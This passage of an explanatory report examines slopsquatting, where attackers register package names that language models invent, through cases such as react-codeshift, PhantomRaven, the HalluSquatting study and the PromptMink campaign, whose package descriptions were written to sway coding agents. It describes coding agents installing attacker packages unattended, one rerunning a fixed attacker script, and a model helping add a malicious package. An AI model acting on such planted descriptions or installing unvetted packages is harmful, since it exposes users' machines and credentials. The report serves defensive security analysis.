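Churilov also found at least 23 names, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, that models suggested in his 2026 test and that had hosted malware before it. Attackers may have collected these names from earlier models, but typosquatters could also have guessed them without a model. The test doesn't show whether any model suggested the names when the malware was uploaded. The 13 npm names are no longer much use to an attacker, because npm holds them.

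### react-codeshift

The best-documented case of an invented name spreading outside a laboratory involves no malware. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was looking for npx commands that named packages nobody had published. The npx tool downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. Eriksen recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that one name, react-codeshift, kept coming up on GitHub.

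He traced it to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 "agent skills" written by a language model. A skill is a text file with instructions for doing a particular job. It is meant for a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run commands. At least two of the skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

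People then copied the files without checking them. About 100 copies of the repository kept the skill in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories, none of them prominent.

Eriksen registered react-codeshift on 14 January and left it empty. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. In his experience, a package that nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is plausible, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent, a person running the command or a curious researcher downloaded the package.

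The 237 repositories only contained the command, but some later accounts say they downloaded the package. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that all 237 did so automatically within weeks, and a summary of an article in the security magazine CSO also describes downloads from 237 repositories. Eriksen's figures show a dozen downloads after the first day, and those could have come from fewer machines.

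The evidence that a model invented the name is stronger for react-codeshift than for huggingface-cli, because the original file was machine-written and there was no real tool called react-codeshift whose name people could have mistaken for the name of its package. But the evidence that people wanted the package is far weaker. Lanyado's package had between 170 and 330 downloads a day, depending on whose total is right, while Eriksen's settled at two or three a day.

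The case weakens one of the conditions for a successful attack, that the model must keep repeating the name. Here a model may have needed to invent the name only once, because people then spread it by copying the file. An attacker could find such names by searching GitHub, without prompting a model.

Even without AI, people create the same opening for attackers by naming packages that do not exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen explains that he began his search after finding a command for a nonexistent package in the official documentation of MikroORM, a database library. If a criminal had registered that name, people could easily have mistaken the attack for slopsquatting.

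### The malicious npm packages of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Koi Security reported a campaign it called PhantomRaven, in which apparently one person had published 126 malicious packages on npm since August. The packages had been downloaded 86,434 times in total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*, and at least 80 were still available when Koi published its report. More waves followed between November 2025 and February 2026, according to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

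The malware searched developers' machines for email addresses and for the access tokens that let programs publish packages or change code. Koi also says that the attacker chose the package names to exploit AI hallucinations, but it offers little evidence for this. Its main example is unused-imports, which resembles the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi writes that an AI assistant "might suggest" the shorter name and says that people installed the packages because of AI recommendations, but it doesn't show a model recommending any of them.

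The names have other possible explanations. ESLint, the code-checking tool that the real package extends, has long let developers leave out "eslint-plugin-" in their settings files, so many of them already write "unused-imports". A person could easily try to install the package under that name. Many of the other packages have names that look internal to a company, including several that contain "airbnb" or "gitlab". Those names would suit a dependency confusion attack better than one that relies on names invented by AI.

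Aikido has also suggested that unused-imports may be a case of slopsquatting, but it is one of the PhantomRaven packages, so it isn't a second incident. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that the package still had 233 downloads a week in early February. She says these could come from AI advice, outdated documentation or other packages that depend on it. Her company thinks slopsquatting is happening, but she writes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

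A larger wave came in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes 788 packages, most of them published within 48 hours. That is about one every four minutes, so the attacker had probably automated the uploads. When a developer's program loaded one of the packages, the package downloaded malware that stole data and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Because the code ran when the package was loaded, it got around npm's new restrictions on install scripts.

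Despite its report's title, OpenSourceMalware says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. It did not test any language models. The packages it analyzed had links to Russian financial companies and mobile payments, and its researchers suspect a connection with an earlier campaign of more than 250 packages. Attackers could have done all of this without a language model. But Loupia (2026) states the link to AI hallucinations as fact in the headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*.

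These claims would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask models available before August 2025 for help with the relevant tasks and count how often the PhantomRaven names came up. Testing the August 2026 names would be even easier because many of the models are still in use. If the names came up often, this would be good evidence that a slopsquatter could have chosen them, though typosquatters might still have reached them independently.

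### When a coding agent installs the package

In Lanyado's original scenario, a person types the install command and has a chance to notice a wrong name. A coding agent with permission to run commands can install the package itself, and Durnas points out that some users turn off confirmation requests. Even when npx asks whether to install a missing package, Eriksen expects the agent to agree, as most people would. The new restrictions on install scripts don't help much with npx, because its purpose is to run the package.

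In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit demonstrated an attack of this sort, which they called HalluSquatting. The attacker registers a name that AI assistants tend to invent and waits for one of them to fetch what is stored there. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* explains that the attacker doesn't need a direct channel to the victim, whereas many attacks on AI assistants hide instructions in an email or another message that the assistant will read. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026) warns that the attack could be used to build large botnets, networks of hijacked computers.

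The researchers' paper, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), includes tests on add-ons for personal assistants as well as on coding tools. In a controlled test, the researchers got their own code to run through three assistants already in public use. Once, an agent fixed an error in their script and ran it again. Compared with the arangodb demonstration, this is stronger evidence that the whole attack can work without a person approving each step, but the researchers were again the attackers.

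Agents can also make the attack harder, because an agent that looks up a name and finds nothing can correct itself before the user sees the mistake. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that coding agents with tools for checking packages invent fewer names but still invent some. Churilov did not test agents, so his rates may be too high for agents that check a registry.

Criminals can also reach agents more directly, without waiting for a model to invent a package name. In a campaign called PromptMink, a North Korean hacking group published malicious packages under names of its own, with descriptions written to persuade coding agents to choose them. According to the summary of CSO's article, Anthropic's model Claude Opus helped write a change that added one of the packages to a real project.

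### How well Lanyado's checks work

In 2024, Lanyado advised developers to verify a model's answer and then check an unfamiliar package's community, maintenance record, known vulnerabilities, GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), number of code changes and publication date. He also recommended a security scan before using the package in a finished product. The 2024 post, which reported 30,000 downloads of an empty package, omitted download counts from the recommended checks, though he had included them in his 2023 advice.

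Age is probably the most useful of these checks, since a slopsquatter has to register the name after a model invents it, though a patient attacker could register a name and leave the package harmless for a year. In *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a package that an attacker had registered. The engineer saw that the repository was a few days old, with almost no downloads, and stopped. If the story is accurate, it is a real case of slopsquatting that nearly succeeded. But it is second-hand, and Churchill names neither the package nor the model.

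A very low download count is a reason for suspicion, but scanners and scripts can inflate the number, so a high count doesn't show that a package is safe. The malicious PhantomRaven packages averaged nearly 700 downloads each.

Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, and it can mislead even when there is no attacker. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that suggests installing "tabula", instead of tabula-py, to extract tables from PDF files. The "tabula" package on PyPI is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012.

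Schipper took the example from *Names Can Hurt*, in which Raj and Sahu (2026) built an automatic detector for suspicious Python packages. Half of the 179 suggestions it flagged already existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. This doesn't mean that attackers had registered them. Of these 90 or so, 36 were "pil", and PIL is the correct name for importing Pillow, a real image package. Many of these flags may therefore be false alarms about correct code. The detector relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, both of which an attacker could fake.

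The same weakness affects attempts to train models not to invent package names. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and colleagues that uses the registry to label names as real or invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method will label it as real, and the trained model may still recommend it.

Asking the model about a package doesn't verify it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan made up packages and asked 17 models for help with them. In one case, the model said the package came from Microsoft and explained how to install it. A developer who trusted that answer would have had less reason to check who published the package.

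Durnas recommends checking who registered the package, when, and whether this fits the project it claims to belong to. For most packages, a developer can do this by starting from the project's official website and following its install instructions. This would have caught arangodb and huggingface-cli, but not the missing MikroORM package, because the official instructions were wrong. A package's page does not always reveal malware either. The PhantomRaven packages appeared only to print a greeting, and npm listed them as having no dependencies, because the malicious code came from the attacker's server during installation.

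An agent that installs packages unattended needs a rule that takes effect before the install command runs. CSO reports that security agencies recommend limiting agents to approved packages and requiring a person's consent for anything new. An approved list blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it, as long as its maintainers don't add packages just because they appear in a model's output.
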